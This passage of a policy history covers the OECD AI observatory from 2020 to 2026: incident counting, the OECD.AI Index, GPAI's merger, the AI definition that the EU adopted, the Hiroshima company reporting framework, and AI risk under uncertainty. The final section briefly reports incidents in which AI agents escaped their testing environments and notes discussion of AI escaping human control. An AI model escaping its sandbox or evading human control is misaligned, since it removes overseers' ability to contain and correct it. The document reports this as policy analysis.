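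Their case study, on chatbots that encourage or fail to discourage self-harm among American users, shows how misleading a count of entries can be. They searched the AI Incident Database, a separate collection also based largely on news, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. But three of the twelve were reports of safety tests, and three others each covered many cases, including a statement from OpenAI about the number of users affected. They estimated that there were between about 10,000 and 110,000 such conversations in 2025.

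AIM is still useful for finding out what kinds of things are going wrong, though not for judging whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues themselves use news databases to set a minimum for harm, since the true figure can't be lower than what reporters have documented. They also point out that the mandatory reporting schemes in Europe and California are narrow and don't require the authorities to publish the reports. For most kinds of AI harm, the public therefore has little information besides the news.

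### The OECD.AI Index

On 19 February 2026 the OECD (2026) published the OECD.AI Index, its most direct attempt to measure how far governments have carried out the Principles. It has five components, one for each of the Principles' recommendations to governments, from research investment to international co-operation. Each component is divided into sub-components, which are measured by one or more indicators, 28 in all.

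Because the indicators come in different units and some countries lack data, the OECD (2026) estimates missing values, converts the indicators to a common scale, weights them and combines them. The choice of weights can change how countries compare. For example, a country that scores 0.9 on research and 0.3 on skills ties with one that scores 0.6 on both if the weights are equal. If skills count double, the first country drops to 0.5 and the second stays at 0.6, although neither has changed any policy. The OECD tested how sensitive its results were to such choices, according to NRAT's *ОЕСР* (2026), a summary from Ukraine's national repository of academic texts. The results differed widely between countries and between components.

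The OECD says the Index is "not intended as a country ranking" and doesn't measure implementation in absolute terms. Newspapers and ministers will probably rank countries anyway, as they tend to with national scores. The component scores are more useful, because a government can see whether it lags on skills, for example, and then look in the policy database for countries that do better. But the Index mainly covers policies, institutions and conditions for AI, so it only partly shows what Schoenstein wanted to know in 2020, which was whether policies work.

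One of the OECD expert group's aims was to inform the 2024 review of the Principles, but the Index came out about two years after that review was due. The first results cover 2023 and 2024, so they are already dated in a field that changes as fast as AI. The OECD plans to update the scores every year but warns that the indicators may change between editions, so a higher score won't always mean that a country has made progress.

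The expert group had also wanted to cover as many countries as possible. So far the Index covers only OECD members. The OECD hopes to add other Adherents and members of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international group that partnered with the OECD in 2024, as comparable data become available. Argentina and Brazil, which signed the Principles in 2019, had no scores in the first edition, and neither did India or China.

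## The observatory in international AI governance, 2020–2026

### The Global Partnership on AI

Less than four months after the observatory's launch, the OECD in Paris became host to the secretariat of another AI body, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). Canada and France had proposed the partnership in 2018. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded it on 15 June 2020, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). The founders included India and Singapore, which are not OECD members, but not China. GPAI's experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, with support from centres in Montreal and Paris.

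For four years after the observatory's launch, the OECD housed both it and GPAI. GPAI concentrated on applied research, while the observatory compared what governments were doing. In practice they overlapped a good deal. Both followed AI's effects on jobs, for example, and both had a network of outside experts. Michael Sellitto of Stanford had complained at the launch that there were too many AI initiatives.

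The OECD and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) formed an "integrated partnership" under the GPAI name at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024 (OECD, 2024). Its 44 member countries were the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, and the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* now lists 46 countries and the EU.

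The OECD calls the observatory the "primary vector" by which these governments put the Principles into practice. The merger mainly changed who steers the work. The observatory grew out of a committee of OECD members, whereas GPAI's members take part on an equal footing, so Senegal formally has as much say over the partnership's programme as Germany. Ministers set the general direction in a Council, and a Plenary of all members meets twice a year to approve the programme. When the Council met on 20 February 2026, ministers' priorities included wider tracking of public policies and new live data on computing capacity and AI investment, according to the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026). The merger also combined the two expert networks into a community of more than 500 specialists, compared with about 60 listed for the first ONE AI meeting.

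To join the partnership behind the observatory, a country must adhere to the OECD AI Principles, show an active role in responsible AI "grounded in human rights", be able to nominate experts and pay €20,000 a year. Existing members decide by consensus, so none of them blocked Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy. At the launch, Lynne Parker of the White House had praised the OECD as a group of like-minded democracies, a description that no longer fits the partnership. Ulrik Knudsen had promised wider membership that day, but it makes the human rights condition look less demanding than its wording suggests.

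### A definition of AI that reached the statute book

In 2020, Michael Schoenstein of the German labour ministry asked for agreement on what governments mean by AI. The 2019 Principles already defined AI as systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". This definition fits chatbots poorly, because they write text and nobody gives them a full list of objectives. The OECD Council therefore revised it on 8 November 2023.

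The OECD explained each change. Objectives can now be "explicit or implicit" because a language model acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from people's feedback on its answers. The OECD added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the Principles cover generative AI. The new reference to adaptiveness covers systems that keep changing after release, such as a voice recogniser that adjusts to its user.

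On 9 December 2023, EU negotiators announced a provisional deal on the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI. The definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) of the final Act, adopted in 2024, is nearly the same as the OECD's.

| Element | OECD definition, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | "machine-based system" | Same words |
| Autonomy | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
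| Adaptiveness | Systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |
| Objectives | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Same words |
| Method | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same words |
| Outputs | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Same words |
| Effect | Outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Same words |

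The EU and OECD definitions of an AI system differ only in their phrases on autonomy and adaptiveness. The EU's "may" makes clear that a system can count as AI without adapting after release. Its phrase on autonomy is close to the OECD's 2019 wording and keeps the same ambiguity. The OECD had dropped that wording because readers could take it to mean that a single system's autonomy changes over time.

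Several sources document in general terms that the EU's AI Act borrowed its definition of AI from the OECD. The Council of the EU, which represents member governments, announced in a press release, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), that the compromise aligned the definition with the OECD's approach. *Spotlight AI Act*, a report in the European law journal eucrim, quoted the OECD's wording as the agreed model. Recital 12 of the Act is vaguer and refers only to alignment with international organisations working on AI. The EU also influenced the OECD, which gave alignment with rule-making in the EU and Japan as a reason for revising its definition before the EU adopted it.

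This is stronger evidence of the OECD's influence on law than anything in the observatory's databases, although the credit belongs mainly to the Council and the experts who negotiated the wording. The OECD helped shape which systems the law covers, which is a smaller influence than shaping what the law requires. The EU wanted clear criteria for separating AI from simpler software. In the OECD's *What is AI?*, Marko Grobelnik, Karine Perset and Stuart Russell concede that there is "no clear red line" between the two, and they count some systems built from hand-written rules as AI. Regulators and courts will have to settle the borderline cases. Governments must also decide for themselves who is liable when a system causes harm.

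Adaptiveness raises a harder regulatory problem. If a company tests a recruitment tool for bias before release and the tool keeps learning, the results may no longer hold a year later. Grobelnik, Perset and Russell suggest automated testing as part of the adaptation process, which they expect to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

Ministers revised the Principles on 3 May 2024, after the five-year review that the Council had ordered in 2019. They kept the five principles and five recommendations but changed the text under several of them. Under the new text, people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down an AI system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This change comes closest to the worries about control that were missing from the published record of the launch. Ministers also addressed false and misleading information spread with AI, referred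 explicitly to environmental sustainability, and urged governments to make their rules work together.

### Company reports for the G7

The observatory at first compared governments' AI policies. It now also publishes reports from companies, at the request of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

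The code lists 11 actions for developers. They should find and reduce risks before release, and watch for weaknesses and misuse afterwards. They should publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, disclose their risk management policies, and secure their systems against intruders. They should also help people recognise AI-generated content, invest in safety research, apply AI to problems such as climate change and disease, support technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

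In March 2024 G7 ministers agreed to monitor, with the OECD's help, how organisations applied the code, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues recount in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026). The OECD wrote a questionnaire of 39 questions under seven themes, tested it that summer and launched it at its headquarters on 7 February 2025, according to an OECD notice. Organisations answer voluntarily, and the observatory publishes their answers in full.

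The observatory published 25 reports in 2025, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon reported that year, as did Google, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework, which has a simpler form, distinguishes model developers from the organisations that use the models, and includes questions about AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with limited supervision.

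Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026. Nine came from France, seven from Japan, six from the United States and four from Canada. No French organisation had reported the year before. France's G7 presidency in 2026 and the launch of version 2.0 in Paris probably explain much of the change. The organisations that reported included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, the Canadian developer Cohere, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in Korea.

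At the end of November 2026, the OECD's list included reports from several of the leading American laboratories but none from Meta, xAI or Mistral AI, although Mistral had pledged one in May. Amazon had made the same pledge but had not reported since October 2025. The list also had no reports from Chinese developers. Those based in China are ineligible because organisations must be based in an OECD or GPAI member country or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the Principles, and China is none of these.

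### What the companies disclose

Bogen and colleagues, mainly from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research and policy organisations, read the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and one focused more on models. One company could therefore answer a question about its practices as a whole while another answered the same question about a particular model.

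The reports also gave few results. Many organisations described red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, but they rarely gave figures such as error rates. A customer could not tell how many faults the testers had found or whether anyone had fixed them. Most organisations also did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned. Bogen and colleagues found that some of the best-known developers, which had the staff to answer in detail, relied heavily on links to their own published policies.

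Version 2.0 combines tick-boxes with written answers, which makes counting easier. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 described specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other software the model can reach.

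That last figure is worrying because much of an agent's risk comes from what it can access. If a model only drafts a mistaken refund, an employee has a chance to catch the error, but the same model with access to the company's bank account could pay the money out. Some of the other 18 organisations may assess whole systems but not have mentioned it. An organisation may also describe a careful process that its engineers seldom follow.

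The OECD does not verify organisations' reports before publishing them, and it warns that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. The rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* required staff to confirm that an organisation was eligible, had answered every question and had supplied working links. They also allowed the OECD to remove an organisation whose report proved inaccurate or whose conduct did not match it. But if staff do not check whether a report is accurate, a journalist, customer or former employee would have to find any inaccuracy or mismatch.

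### The dispute over the OECD's authority

Bogen and colleagues give the best arguments for the reporting framework and most of the arguments against it. They argue that writing a report pushes a company to decide who is responsible for which risks and to notice gaps, and that the reports let business customers compare suppliers and researchers see which practices are becoming common. Because the G7 countries agreed on the framework, it may also lead companies in different countries to use more of the same terms. They also warn that readers and participants may come to see the reports as public relations if they don't know how companies carry out what they describe.

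They recommend clearer questions, some figures, and a statement of which parts outside auditors have checked. But reporting is voluntary, and companies with weaker practices have little reason to welcome a format that exposes them. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the participating organisations and heard objections to a proposal to score the reports. The OECD has adopted the easier suggestions, such as tick-boxes and separate questions for different roles. Scores or compulsory audits would make the reports much more informative, but could well drive some participants away.

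Brookings receives funding from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which have filed reports, and one of the study's contributors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it appeared. The study states that donations did not influence it, and its criticism of the large developers supports this. Its survey of 110 people is weaker evidence, because it recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. About half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail, and awareness among AI professionals in general may well be lower.

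Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, see the framework as a complement to binding law. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* they report that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 concern matters that EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, are strongly or partly aligned with the EU's requirements. A company that has done the work for the EU can reuse much of it, and the public can see a version. For a company outside the EU's reach, though, the framework has no legal force.

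Critics also point to the OECD's limited membership. Bogen and colleagues count 57 countries in a "Friends Group" that supports the Hiroshima process, and found that organisations from 13 of them, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, could not report. This is less certain for three of the 13 (Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus), because the EU's own adherence to the Principles might make their organisations eligible.

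The United Nations includes far more countries than the OECD. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which Sasha Rubel had presented in Paris while it was still in preparation, in November 2021. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all UN members. China and most African countries can take part in the Dialogue but do not belong to GPAI, whose only African member is Senegal. The OECD has a smaller group of countries willing to supply comparable data, and a staff that has spent years working out how to compare it. Governments have good reason to use the OECD's work when they need a definition or an example to copy, whether or not they are members, but they are more likely to want a vote when asked to accept limits on their own AI industries.

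China is also building an alternative. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The organisation is independent of the UN, though Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. It began with fewer members than GPAI has now, but about twice as many as GPAI had at its founding. The OECD, which Sellitto hoped would become a centre of gravity, now has a competitor with a different membership and a powerful sponsor.

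The OECD has meanwhile done some of the outreach that Knudsen promised. Its *From dialogue to delivery* describes workshops in Bangkok in 2025 and 2026, where Southeast Asian officials helped develop a toolkit for mapping a country's AI policies and choosing priorities. Participants wanted help deciding what to do first and how to co-ordinate ministries. The workshops give non-members some influence over the toolkit, though not over the Principles on which the OECD's work is based.

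### Risks that governments cannot estimate

In 2020 the OECD's Audrey Plonk hoped that better information would make policymakers less fearful of AI, and had heard nobody call for it to be shut down. On 4 December 2026 the observatory published *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* by Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé. The article opens with recent incidents in which agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments, and with the debate over whether AI development should slow down.

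They argue that better information may not arrive in time. Conventional risk assessment combines the likelihood of an event with the damage it would do. An insurer can do this for house fires because it has decades of records. For many AI risks there are few records, the models change quickly, and behaviour in tests does not always predict behaviour in use. Governments may know that AI can help with some cyberattacks without knowing how many more attacks to expect.

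The article draws on a guide, written by three researchers with support from the Canadian AI institute Mila, that recommends making society more resilient instead of relying only on predictions. Governments can reduce weak points, stop harm from spreading and keep the ability to change course. For instance, a hospital with offline copies of its records can better survive a cyberattack, whether or not the attackers used AI. This approach is sensible for harms that a society can recover from, but less reassuring for a catastrophe that leaves no chance to adapt, where preventing the first failure matters most.

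Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé wrote in their own names, and the observatory states in a disclaimer that their views are not necessarily those of the OECD or its member countries. But the observatory now publishes discussion of the possibility that AI systems could escape human control, a subject absent from the OECD's publicity for the launch.
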